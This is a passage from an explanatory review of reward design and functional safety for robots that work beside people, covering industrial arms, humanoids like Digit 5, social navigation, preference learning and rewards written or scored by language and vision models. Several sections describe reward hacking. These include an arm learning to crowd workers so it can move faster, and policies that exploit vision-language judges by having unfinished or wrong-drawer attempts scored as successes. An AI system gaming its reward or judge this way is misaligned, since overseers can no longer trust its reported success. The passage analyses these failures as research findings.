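In a typical cell, a laser scanner measures the distance to the worker, and a separate safety controller slows or stops the arm. The learned policy can't overrule this controller, partly because engineers can calculate how often such a controller will fail. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop whose controller and signal modules have a dangerous failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in 200 million hours. The calculation uses the known failure rates of the parts and accounts for duplicated components and self-tests that detect most faults.

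No comparable calculation exists for a large neural network trained on a reward. Van Der Meer and colleagues' navigation policies hit people on 0.3 per cent of trips at worst. If each trip lasted a minute, that would mean one collision every five and a half hours. A quiet factory might see far fewer collisions than their cluttered simulation, but the gap between five and a half hours and 200 million hours is enormous.

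Another reason is that changing the weight on cycle time means retraining the policy, and tests of the old policy are weak evidence of how the new one will behave. The safety controller is unchanged, so the factory can keep relying on its assessment as long as the layout and the robot's stopping performance do not change. A designer can also build the separation rule into the motion controller, as *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) does, though the sensors and computers that enforce it still need safety ratings.

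### What the reward still decides

The reward still determines which part the arm fetches, which way it moves, where it hands the part over and whether it waits. With a safety limit, even a reward based only on cycle time can favour more considerate motion.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which the arm stops when the worker enters an inner field and moves at full speed when the worker is outside an outer one. In between, its speed rises in a straight line with distance d:

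speed = full speed × (d − inner boundary) / (outer boundary − inner boundary)

For the small arm above, with a full speed of 1 m/s and a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the formula gives an inner boundary of 25 cm and an outer one of 1.38 m. Suppose the direct path to the next part is 1 m long and stays 50 cm from the worker. The safety controller limits the arm to 0.22 m/s, so the move takes 4.5 seconds. A detour of 1.6 m that stays 1.1 m away allows 0.75 m/s and takes 2.1 seconds, so an arm rewarded only for speed will take the detour.

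This works only if the simulator includes the safety controller. An arm trained without it would learn that the direct path takes one second and keep choosing that path on the factory floor.

The speed limit also creates an incentive for the arm to keep the worker away. If the arm moves faster whenever the worker stands back, it can earn more reward by holding its elbow where the worker usually stands. It could do this without breaking the separation rule by moving there slowly or while the worker is elsewhere. A penalty for the worker's waiting time would discourage this, provided that the sensors can distinguish a worker who is waiting from one who has stepped back to rest.

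### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Safety controllers for robot arms rely on the arm braking and staying where it is when it loses power. A two-legged robot has to balance actively, so it falls if the controller cuts the power while it is walking. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the fail-passive gap.

A *category 0 stop* cuts a machine's power immediately, while a *category 1 stop* keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest. A humanoid needs something like a category 1 stop, and may need power even afterwards to stay standing.

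Ding and colleagues set up a 3 by 1.5 m cell to find out how much of the problem existing methods can solve. In it, a Unitree G1 humanoid picks up and puts down a one-inch cube, and a light curtain guards the open side. If anyone crosses the curtain, a safety controller wirelessly commands the robot to stop, and the robot halts in a balanced stance until an operator resets it. The robot also stands still if the connection fails. The light curtain and the controller are standard parts that engineers can assess with standard methods, but stopping in a balanced stance depends on the robot's own balancing software, which runs on a computer without a safety rating.

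A safety controller can override a learned policy on a robot arm by cutting the arm's power, but on a humanoid it has to rely on the balancing policy to carry out the stop. When developers train that policy by reinforcement learning, as they often do, the reward for balance becomes part of the safety case. If the reward covers walking and standing but not sudden stops in mid-step, the robot may fall just when somebody is close. Ding and colleagues cite one attempt to fix this, a neural network that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before it no longer can. The network outputs a probability, which inspectors cannot yet certify.

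### The robot that sits down

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company dealt with the same problem in its humanoid, Digit. An early version had an external safety controller, and the robot fell if it lost communication with that controller. The company then added an onboard safety computer and a category 1 stop. It still kept every deployed robot behind barriers.

Agility Robotics unveiled the Digit 5 robot on 15 September 2026 in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026). According to the release, quoted in Pearl's *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (2026), the robot monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) describes the company's video, in which the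 robot lowers itself when a person comes round a corner.

Stability probably explains this better than cowering, which is how both journalists describe it. Digit 5 weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, according to 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). If it toppled, it could hit anyone within about two metres. Once it sits, its weight is low and it has a much shorter distance to fall, so losing power should be far less dangerous. Sitting down is the difficult part, since the robot still has to balance on the way.

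Agility aims for what it calls *cooperative safety*, in which people and robots share a space at a safe distance. Melonee Wise, then the company's product chief, told Tech Briefs (2025) that collaborative safety goes further by letting a person and a robot handle the same object. Digit 5 is therefore not meant to hand parts to a worker. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Digit 5 signals with lights or sounds before it moves, and that legged robots are still less predictable and riskier than wheeled ones.

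Agility reports 65,000 hours of operation, but those hours can't establish that its robots are safe enough. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in that time, they would show only that the failure rate is below about one in 22,000 hours, at 95 per cent confidence. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the safety computer in the earlier Digit met performance level d. That level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, and showing this by operation alone would take about 3 million hours without a failure. The existing hours also come from robots behind barriers, so they provide little evidence about how well a robot detects people.

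Sitting down also takes time. If Digit needed ten seconds to sit and stand up again, and met two people a minute, it would lose a third of its working time. A reward for output would then favour routes with fewer people, which is harmless, but a warehouse manager with the same target might tell people to keep out of the robot's aisle.

### A standard still in draft

No published ISO standard covers self-balancing robots. According to a notice from MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology, the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, and ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around. The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* defines its subject as robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without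 power.

In June 2026 the text was a committee draft under consultation. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests completion in 2028. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and a second part will cover how companies install the robots. An Agility employee leads the project. Manufacturers often help write standards and know the hazards best, but they also have an interest in rules that their own robots can meet.

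Humanoid sales are moving faster, and Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) cites a projection that companies will ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026.

### Who sets the pace

A robot can keep the right distance all day and still exhaust a worker. There is little research on this. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with ethical and social effects. However, the structure of the rewards shows where the pressure on workers would come from.

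Suppose a worker takes 40 seconds to fit a part, and the robot can offer the next one either at once or after a 10-second pause. The worker fits 90 parts an hour without the pause and 72 with it, so a reward of one point per part favours offering the next part at once. To fit the 18 extra parts, the worker loses 12 minutes of short breaks each hour.

Adding a penalty for waiting time makes this worse, even if the designer meant it as a courtesy to the worker, because rest is then scored as delay. If each training episode ends when a part is finished, the score doesn't include fatigue at all. A robot that adapts to its partner can also keep raising the pace. If the worker hurries one afternoon and needs only 36 seconds, the robot may plan for 36 seconds the next morning.

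A constraint would handle this better than another penalty. The robot could offer a part only when the worker asks for one, or never exceed a rate the workers have agreed to. The robot could still learn from the reward where and how to present the part. The worker would control the pace, as far as the employer's targets allow.

### One body for everyone

Posture scores use the same joint-angle ranges for everyone, but a robot that hands over parts at a fixed height gives different workers different joint angles. For example, a robot might offer parts at 1.10 m to a worker who lets the upper arm hang and bends only the elbow. In this example, the elbow is at 63 per cent of the worker's height, and the distance from elbow to grip is 20 per cent of the worker's height.

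| Worker's height | Elbow angle | Within 80 to 120 degrees? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 m | 59° | No |
| 1.75 m | 90° | Yes |
| 1.90 m | 105° | Yes |

The shortest worker has to fold the arm tightly or raise the shoulder for every part on every shift. A designer who checked only the worker of average height would miss this, because that worker's elbow position would look perfect. Averaging the score over the whole team would also hide the problem if most of the team were tall.

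Adjusting the height to each worker would solve this case, but not every case. Someone with a stiff elbow may find 130 degrees comfortable and 100 painful. The smooth score gives 0 to the comfortable position, so a robot that follows it will keep steering the worker towards painful angles. That worker needs a way to set the range without explaining a medical condition to a supervisor.

### What the robot has to record

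Keeping a safe distance requires only the worker's current position. Better rewards need more data, such as joint angles throughout the shift for a posture score and a record of when each worker starts and finishes for a waiting-time term. The same records would let an employer see which workers are slow, which take breaks and whose backs are getting stiffer.

Tracking workers can start with a sensible purpose. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* describes a method for setting safety zones in which a camera box tracks the people in a cell and maps where they spend their time. Software then proposes new zones and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and use of space, but not on the worker's effort. The map can be made without names, but if a cell has one operator per shift, the time of day is enough to identify the person.

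A worker whose job is to stand next to the robot can't refuse it as easily as the academics in Axelsson and colleagues' workshops could refuse a wellbeing robot. The system could calculate the worker's posture score on the robot and delete the joint angles within seconds, because the score alone would be enough to adjust the next handover. It could not delete a map of people's movements around the cell that quickly, because the map is useful only after many hours of data.

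## Learning the reward from people

The worker with the stiff elbow could teach the robot a comfortable handover without mentioning a medical condition. They might guide the robot's arm through a good handover, choose the better of two handovers, or push the robot's arm down when it comes in too high. Each of these gives the robot evidence about a reward function that nobody has written down.

### Recordings of what people do

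*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from examples of behaviour. For a robot in a corridor, the examples can be recordings of pedestrians.

The difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If the reward is zero everywhere, every path is equally good, so no recording can contradict it. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), used a method called maximum entropy, which Ziebart and colleagues had introduced in 2008. It predicts how often people take each path:

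P(path) = exp(−θ · f(path)) / Z

Here f(path) is the list of the path's features, such as its length and the number of close passes, and θ is the list of their penalty weights. Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training raises a feature's weight if its average is higher in the predicted paths than in the recorded ones, lowers the weight if the average is lower, and stops when the averages match.

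Matching averages is not enough, because different behavior can produce the same averages. For example, the average gap is the same whether everyone passes on the left or half pass on each side. The maximum entropy method uses the most evenly spread probabilities that match the averages, which adds no assumptions beyond them. A cost of zero no longer fits, because it would mean people take every path equally often.

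The weights can still be ambiguous. Suppose 80 of 100 people passing the nurse at the trolley take a wide route that adds a metre, and the other 20 squeeze past. Any weights fit this split if the penalty for a close pass is ln 4 = 1.39 larger than the penalty for an extra metre. Penalties of 1.39 for a close pass and 0 for a metre fit, and so do 11.39 and 10. If the detour were 3 m long, the first pair would still predict that 80 per cent of people take it, while the second would predict that practically nobody does. Training that starts with both penalties at zero ends at 0.69 for a close pass and −0.69 for a metre, so the robot would earn reward for driving further than necessary. Adding recordings of people walking straight down an empty corridor would correct this.

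Kretzschmar and colleagues model the paths of everyone in an encounter together, including whether they pass each other on the left or the right. The robot uses this model to predict how people will move and to choose its own path. In a Turing test, people judged the model's paths to be more human than those of other methods. The researchers also ran it on a physical robot in an office. The model assumes that everyone cooperates, which the researchers consider reasonable in an office but not in an evacuation.

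Later work changed the features and the data. Gonon and Billard (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination*, added a feature that anticipates collisions and learned its weight from public recordings of crowds. They assumed each recorded path was locally optimal, meaning no small change would have lowered its cost. Fahad, Chen and Guo, in *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which can learn that a close pass matters more at high speed without a designer specifying this.

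### Why a robot should not always copy pedestrians

*Sample Efficient Social Navigation* (2021) states the assumption behind much of this work, that pedestrians already behave as a robot should. The assumption is doubtful for a loaded robot cart, since people may want more distance from it than from a colleague. Staff also hurry, cut corners and read their phones while walking, and a robot that imitates them will copy these habits, along with any prejudice in how staff steer around one another.

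A path can look human and still be unwelcome from a machine, so the Turing test does not address this problem. Kretzschmar and colleagues acknowledge that copying people may be undesirable in some applications. Their alternative is to have someone drive the robot by remote control past real pedestrians and train the robot on those demonstrations. The demonstrations show how a person thinks a robot should move, but someone has to produce each one, whereas many recordings of pedestrians already exist.

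### Choosing between two trips

It is often easier to recognise good driving than to demonstrate it. *Preference learning* fits a reward function to people's choices between pairs of behaviours. The usual model is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which R is the total reward of a trip:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

The predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50 per cent if the two totals are equal and 73 per cent if A's total is one point higher.

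Suppose a robot can pass a patient in two ways, and its reward function subtracts 0.5 for every second the pass takes and adds 1 for every metre between the robot and the patient at their closest point.

| | Slow, wide pass | Fast, close pass |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 s | 10 s |
| Closest gap | 0.9 m | 0.3 m |
| Total reward | −5.1 | −4.7 |

The formula gives the wide pass a 40 per cent chance of being the patient's choice. The patient chooses it anyway, so the weights have to change:

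new weight = old weight + step size × (1 − predicted chance) × (feature of the chosen trip − feature of the rejected trip)

With a step size of 0.1, the weight on time changes by 0.1 × 0.60 × 2 = 0.12, from −0.5 to −0.38. The weight on the gap changes by 0.1 × 0.60 × 0.6 = 0.04, from 1 to 1.04. The predicted chance of choosing the wide pass rises to 47 per cent, and more answers like this one would raise it above 50.

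Most of the change went to the weight on time, so the robot has mainly learned that the patient doesn't mind waiting, when the patient may have cared only about the gap. The split depends on the units. If the designer had measured the gap in tens of centimetres, the same answer would have raised the gap's weight from 1 to 4.6 per metre. Designers can scale the features to similar ranges, but to find out the patient's reason, the robot has to ask a different question, such as a choice between two passes that take equally long.

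The formula can fit inconsistent choices, but it represents them as a weak preference. If people choose the wide pass 90 per cent of the time, its total reward is 2.2 points higher than the close pass's. If they choose it 60 per cent of the time, the difference is only 0.4, which a small gain elsewhere can outweigh. The result is the same whether everyone wavers or 60 per cent of people firmly prefer the wide pass and 40 per cent the close one.

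### From simulated choices to live encounters

In *NaviSTAR*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a reward network on 5,000 choices by more than ten supervisors, who compared short segments of simulated trips and could decline to choose. Eight people then met the physical robot and rated it for comfort and naturalness. Their scores, on a scale from 20 to 100, can be used to compare the learned reward with hand-written rewards for two network designs.

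| Network | Hand-written reward | Reward learned from choices |
|---|---|---|
| New design | 86 | 93 |
| Older design | 80 | 89 |

People preferred the robots with learned rewards in both cases. But those robots also used a different learning algorithm, so the choices may not be the only reason people preferred them. The seven-point gap for the new design corresponds to 0.7 points on the sum of two five-point scales, and seven of the eight participants were men.

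The supervisors also saw encounters from a different position than the participants did, because the simulator draws people as circles seen from above. A supervisor watching a segment can see that the robot misses a pedestrian by half a metre, while the person standing there sees a machine approach and doesn't know yet whether it will turn. The simulation also leaves out noise, size and surprise. None of these studies had the same people judge an encounter both on video and in person, so it is unknown how often their choices would differ.

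### The cost of an answer

At ten seconds each, 5,000 choices take about 14 hours. That is practical for a laboratory, but a hospital might need new choices for every ward and every new model of robot.

*SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human supervisors with a program that uses written criteria to compare 2,000 pairs of simulated segments, each 15 steps long. A segment without a collision beats one with a collision. If the two tie on collisions, the one with more progress towards the goal wins. Time spent too close to pedestrians affects only how strongly the program prefers the winner.

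When the program decides based on progress, it labels the winner as preferred with a probability of 0.7, and closeness can shift this by at most 0.08, so it can never reverse the choice. If the wide pass in the example makes less progress during the segment, the program labels the close pass as better, however uncomfortable it is for the patient. The method saves labour, but its choices come from a hand-written ranking, so somebody still has to get the order right.

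Chen and colleagues tested each resulting reward in 500 simulated trips among six pedestrians, using three algorithms that learn from recorded driving. The table shows the share of trips that succeeded.

| Learning algorithm | Hand-written reward | Human choices | Written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 93.4% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| CQL | 36.4% | 82.6% | 95.4% |
| TD3BC | 82.4% | 62.2% | 90.6% |

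With IQL, the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Human choices helped a lot with CQL but hurt with TD3BC, where the robot ran out of time in 30.8 per cent of trips. That robot also had the lowest collision rate of any trained with TD3BC, 7.0 per cent, so it may have been too cautious rather than badly trained. The success rate measures collisions and arrival, which are also the main criteria in the program's labels, so it favours the automatic method. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the subjectivity of human supervisors, but nobody rated how the robots' driving felt.

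Other methods are designed to get more out of each piece of feedback. *HALO* (2025) combines recorded expert driving with yes-or-no answers to questions about navigation. It ranks many possible actions in each situation, using the Bradley-Terry formula extended from pairs to ranked lists. The learned reward can be used to train a policy or as a cost term in a planner. Success rates were at least 33.3 per cent better than those of earlier camera-based methods.

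### Takeovers as choices

A delivery company already gets feedback whenever an operator takes control of a robot. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Imitation to Alignment*, treat each takeover as a preference for the operator's corrected path over the one the robot had planned. They adjust the policy directly, without learning a reward function. Their formula is like Bradley-Terry, but it uses how likely the policy is to pick each path instead of the path's total reward. Training makes the operator's kind of manoeuvre more likely, while an extra term keeps the policy close to its original behaviour.

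On 16 real pavement routes totalling 2.8 km, the share of the distance under human control fell from 2.0 to 1.2 per cent, or from about 56 m to 34 m. Takeovers per kilometre roughly halved. The share of the distance on which the robot counted as socially compliant rose only from 90.4 to 92.8 per cent.

He and colleagues collected only about 13,000 frames from real takeovers, or about 11 minutes of video if recorded at 20 frames a second. But the policy they corrected had first learned from 300 hours of remote driving by a fleet of 281 robots, along with other large datasets. A hospital with two robots could collect that much takeover data, but not 300 hours of driving.

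Corrections can also reduce some errors while increasing others. In simulation, where a path-planning program supplied the corrections, the basic robot's success rate rose from 42 to 55 per cent and collisions fell from 43 to 31 per cent, but the robot strayed off the pavement in 14 per cent of trials, compared with 1 per cent before. When a human operator supervises through a camera, the operator has to judge the encounter on the pedestrian's behalf. If a pedestrian feels crowded but the operator sees nothing wrong, the operator doesn't take over and the policy gets no correction.

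### What a push on the arm can teach

People standing next to a robot arm can correct it by pushing it. Ordinary controllers treat a push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its old path. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong reward.

Suppose an arm carries a cup of coffee too high above a table, and someone pushes it down. The robot bends the rest of its planned path in the direction of the push while keeping the start and end fixed, and assumes that the person would have preferred the bent path. It then compares the two:

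new weights = old weights + α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

If the bent path has more of some feature, the robot raises that feature's weight. It then replans with the new weights during the task. Because it has learned a weight and not just a new path, it will also stay lower over the next table.

A push usually changes more than the person intended. Suppose features run from 0 to 1 and α is 1. The push raises closeness to the table from 0.3 to 0.6, but it also tips the cup, so uprightness falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The update adds 0.3 to the weight on closeness and subtracts 0.1 from the weight on uprightness. After a few such pushes, the reward gives less weight to keeping the coffee from spilling.

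Losey and colleagues address this by assuming that each push is meant to correct one feature. For every feature, the robot calculates how correcting that feature alone would change the path. It then updates only the weight of the feature whose correction best matches the push. This prevents unintended changes to the other weights, but a person who wants to change two features has to push twice. In a study with a seven-jointed arm that started with the wrong reward, participants taught it the task and preferred it to an arm that did not learn.

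A robot can also misread a push if it interprets it separately from the others in a series. If someone pushes an arm well away from a laptop and then a little way back, the second push on its own looks like a request to move closer to the laptop. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) therefore infers the weights from the whole ordered series.

Teaching a robot by pushing it requires strength and an opportunity to push. A patient with weak arms may not be able to do it, and a factory worker can't correct the motion of an arm that stops whenever anybody comes close.

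### When the robot lacks the right feature

All three kinds of feedback can mislead a robot that has no feature for what the person cares about. Suppose a nurse keeps choosing the route that stays away from one door because the patient behind it is asleep. A robot whose only features are time and distance to people will infer that the nurse likes long routes. More answers make it more certain, and it then takes long routes even on wards where everybody is awake.

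Neural networks reduce the problem, because designers no longer have to list every feature. But a network can learn only from its inputs. The NaviSTAR reward network receives positions, velocities and sizes, which don't show whether a person is asleep, in pain or waiting for test results. If the formula predicts a person's choices no better than a coin toss, the person may be inconsistent, but may also be responding consistently to something the robot cannot observe.

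### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers give feedback too, by writing a reward function. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, not as the definition of it. *Inverse reward design* infers the designer's true reward from the written one and the situations the designer had in mind. It assumes that

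P(written reward, given the true reward) is proportional to exp(β × V)

V is how much true reward a robot would collect in the situations the designer considered if it followed the written reward, and β is how good the designer is at writing rewards. The designer has therefore probably written a reward that works well in those situations, but we can't infer from this how well it works in any others.

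Suppose the designers of the hospital robot tested it only on dry floors, and the written reward has no term for wet ones. The true reward for a metre of wet floor might be −10, 0 or +10. The robot would have driven the same way in the tests under all three, so the written reward gives no reason to favour any of them. The robot then meets 2 m of wet floor. The way round it is 15 m longer, and the robot loses 1 point for each extra metre. If it averages the three possibilities, it expects no penalty for the wet floor and drives straight through. If it plans for the worst case, it takes the detour, because crossing the wet floor could lose it 20 points.

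Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid. The designer's training map had only dirt, grass and a target, but 5 per cent of the test map was lava. Robots that inferred the designer's aim and planned for the worst case entered the lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. The task became much harder when a classifier first labelled every cell as one of the known terrains, because it could mistake lava for the target. A hospital robot has the same weakness if its camera software labels a wet floor as dry.

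The caution also applies to good surprises. A robot that has never encountered an automatic door may avoid it and take a longer route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the robot's uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer. In a hospital, a member of staff would have to answer those questions during a shift.

The method also needs a list of possible true rewards that includes something close to the right one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that this list need not match the rewards a designer is able to write. For example, the robot could consider that noise matters even if the designer's reward covers only time and distance, but only if someone has included noise in the list.

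*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designers' job easier by letting them write a separate reward for each environment, perhaps one for the corridor by day and another for the ward at night. The robot then infers a single true reward that explains them all. The calculation assumes that the designers' mistakes in different environments are independent. If the designers forget sleeping patients every time, the inferred reward will probably leave those patients out too. Even a perfect inference recovers only what the designers wanted, which may differ from what the patients want.

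### Adapting to local conventions

People's preferences also vary by place and day. Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, note that designers typically have to retrain a learned reward model when preferences change. Their robot's policy instead takes weights for speed, efficiency and distance to people as inputs. They train it on many combinations of these weights, so when a user asks for more room, the robot adjusts its driving immediately. The user cannot change the priority of reaching the goal or avoiding collisions.

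A robot may need further training on site to learn a local rule such as keeping left, but a robot that experiments in a corridor can hit people. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to limit the experiments. The pretrained policy turns random noise into a movement, and different noise can produce different sensible movements, such as passing on the left or on the right. The researchers freeze this policy and train a second one that only chooses the noise, so the robot mostly experiments with movements it already does well.

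The basic reward uses the common values of +1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision. To teach a convention, Nagahisa and colleagues subtract 0.25 whenever the robot breaks it, the same penalty as for hitting somebody. If this penalty applies at every quarter-second step, one second on the wrong side cancels out the reward for reaching the goal.

In simulated corridors with five pedestrians, the robot learned to keep left, keep right or stay inside a marked area during 5,000 training trips, with almost no drop in its success rate. The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds, then ran 500 trips per rule on a physical robot that drove among virtual pedestrians. A rival method that adjusts the robot's movements directly collected more reward, but its success rate fell substantially under the keep-left rule, and its trips took longer under both rules. When the penalty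 for breaking a convention is this large, a robot can raise its score by following the convention while getting worse at reaching its destination safely.

No real pedestrians took part, and the researchers wrote the conventions themselves, so the robot did not have to learn from people which side to keep to. The frozen policy also limits what the robot can learn. If the policy never learned to stand beside a lift door until everyone has come out, choosing different noise is unlikely to produce that behaviour, and the hospital would have to retrain the policy.

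## Rewards written or judged by language and vision models

A nurse can say in one sentence that the robot should wait beside the lift until everyone has come out. Engineers can use language models and vision-language models to apply that sentence in three ways. A language model, which generates text and program code, can turn the sentence into reward code before training. A vision-language model, which also takes images as input, can score camera images of the robot by how well they match the sentence. Engineers can also add the sentence to a list of written rules and have a model check the robot's plans against the list while the robot works.

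### Reward code from an instruction

*Eureka* (2023) set the pattern for writing reward code with a language model. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and writes several reward functions. Each one is used to train a policy, and GPT-4 receives a report on how the training went. It then revises the most successful code, and the cycle repeats. The resulting rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one simulated set and on 15 of 20 in another. They also beat those from Language to Rewards, a 2023 system that builds rewards from ready-made components.

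Training a full policy for every candidate reward is slow when the robot has to learn to move through crowds. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs quicker tests first. Its language model, gpt-oss-120B, starts from a simple reward and works on eight variants of it.

1. Each variant scores recorded trips, and a program compares its ranking with a fixed order that puts success first, then progress, then avoiding collisions. The language model alters and combines the variants over ten generations, without any training.
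2. Each variant trains a small policy for 8,000 steps. The language model receives the results, including how often the robot got in people's way, and edits the code. This happens 16 times.
3. Each variant trains a full policy for ten million steps, in three rounds with further edits.

Zhao and colleagues report that a search cost $4.81, compared with $18.02 for CARD, an earlier method. They tested the rewards among up to 20 simulated people who could change their goals mid-trip and did not react to the robot. The last column gives the share of time the robot spent where people were about to walk.

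| Reward | Success | Collisions | Time in people's way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 89.4% | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| *Eureka* | 86.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 93.2% | 4.5% | 7.7% |

The new reward cut collisions by over 40 per cent but nearly doubled the time the robot spent in people's way. When the simulated people kept to fixed goals, that time almost tripled, from 3.1 to 8.9 per cent. Zhao and colleagues describe the robot as giving clusters of people a wider berth, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Intrusion probably rose because the fixed order in the first stage leaves it out, so that stage could not favour variants that left people room. The language model received the intrusion figures later, but its edits did not reduce them.

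### An instruction and the code it might produce

Suppose a pharmacist tells the hospital robot to bring medicine to the ward quickly without disturbing anyone. A language model might write this, for steps of a tenth of a second:

```
def reward(robot, ward, people):
    r = -0.01                            # be quick
    r += 1.0 * metres_gained(robot, ward)
    for person in people:
        if distance(robot, person) < 1.0:
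            r -= 0.1                     # do not disturb
    if arrived(robot, ward):
        r += 10
    return r
```

Every line looks reasonable, but the robot will learn to pass people at top speed because the code penalises time spent near them. If the robot passes a standing nurse at a distance of 60 cm, it is within 1 m of the nurse for 1.6 m of its path. At 2 m/s that takes 8 steps, and the two penalties add up to 0.88. At 0.4 m/s it takes 40 steps, and they add up to 4.4. Multiplying the closeness penalty by the robot's speed would only make that penalty's total equal for the two passes. The designer would have to multiply it by the square of the speed to favour the slow pass.

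The code also leaves out conditions that the pharmacist would never think to mention to a human porter. The bags must not tip over, the wheels must not rattle enough to wake a patient 3 m away behind an open door, and somebody must take the medicine. The robot gets its ten points for reaching the ward even if it leaves the bags in an empty corridor. A language model could probably list most of these conditions if asked, but it couldn't put them in the reward unless the simulator modelled noise, sleep and handovers.

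The simple reward that Zhao and colleagues print as the start of their search has two errors of a more basic kind. The line that measures progress never uses the goal. It returns twice the difference between the robot's distance from its starting point and the length of its last step, so a robot standing still 5 m from the start would earn 10 points at every step, as many as for arriving. Another line, meant to look up the robot's radius, picks out one of its map coordinates instead, so the robot can count as having arrived when it is still metres away. The printed code may differ from the code that ran, and the search was supposed to improve on this first reward. But variable names like "reach_goal_flag" make both mistakes easy to miss.

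### Scoring what the camera sees

A vision-language model can score a robot's behavior without reward code. It takes images or video of the robot, along with the instruction, and returns a probability of success or a rating, which the learning algorithm uses as the reward.

Models still have difficulty judging partial progress. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's July 2026 model assigned video frames to the correct level of progress, out of five, 57.4 per cent of the time, more often than competing models. Guessing would be correct 20 per cent of the time. The model was better at finding the moment when something happens, such as a cup becoming full, with 91.3 per cent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That error may be acceptable for pouring coffee, but a delivery robot moving at 2 m/s travels 1.9 m in 0.96 seconds.

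For robots that work around people, the model's score often goes to a planner. The survey *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026) describes VLM-Social-Nav, which shows a vision-language model what the robot's camera sees and asks how the robot should move. It converts the advice into a social cost and adds that to the costs of a conventional planner. If the advice is to slow down and keep right of a group, fast or left-hand paths get a higher cost. The planner still steers, so a late answer from the model should make the robot less polite but should not stop it from avoiding obstacles.

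Large models often answer late. In *E-SocialNav*, Xiao, Song and colleagues (2026) consider these models impractical for real-time use on robots with little computing power. They trained a small model on a fairly small dataset, and it chose socially compliant behaviour more reliably than general models without such training.

The wording of the prompt also affects which actions a model chooses. In *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models* (2026), a small model chose safer and more accurate actions in crowded or blurry scenes when the prompt asked it to describe the scene, reason about it and compete with its own past performance.

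Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, measured how much the wording of an instruction changes the score a model gives. They took 2,390 videos of real robots handling objects and reworded each instruction about nine times, discarding any version that changed the meaning. The table shows the share of videos that a model rated as a failure under one wording and a success under another.

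| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Result described instead of action, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| RoboReward-4B | 3% | 7% | 9% |

The steadiest model, RoboReward-4B, is small and was trained specifically to score robots. Larger general models were not reliably steadier than smaller ones. A designer could score each video under several wordings and keep the lowest result, but that would take more computing time. Jeung and colleagues did not vary the camera angle, which can matter as much as the wording. For example, a camera on the front of a delivery robot never shows a person who has to jump back after the robot passes.

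### Policies that exploit the judge

A consistent score can still be wrong, and training then reinforces the error. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model judged a robot's attempts to fit a nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task, because the model kept scoring unfinished attempts as successes.

Checking the success rate might not reveal the problem with Luo and colleagues' robot arm, which learned to open the right drawer somewhat more often and the wrong drawer much more often. Robometer, the model that judged its attempts, had passed the usual test, scoring a random success higher than a random failure 85 per cent of the time. But most of those failures achieved very little, which made them easy to recognise. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 per cent of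 the time.

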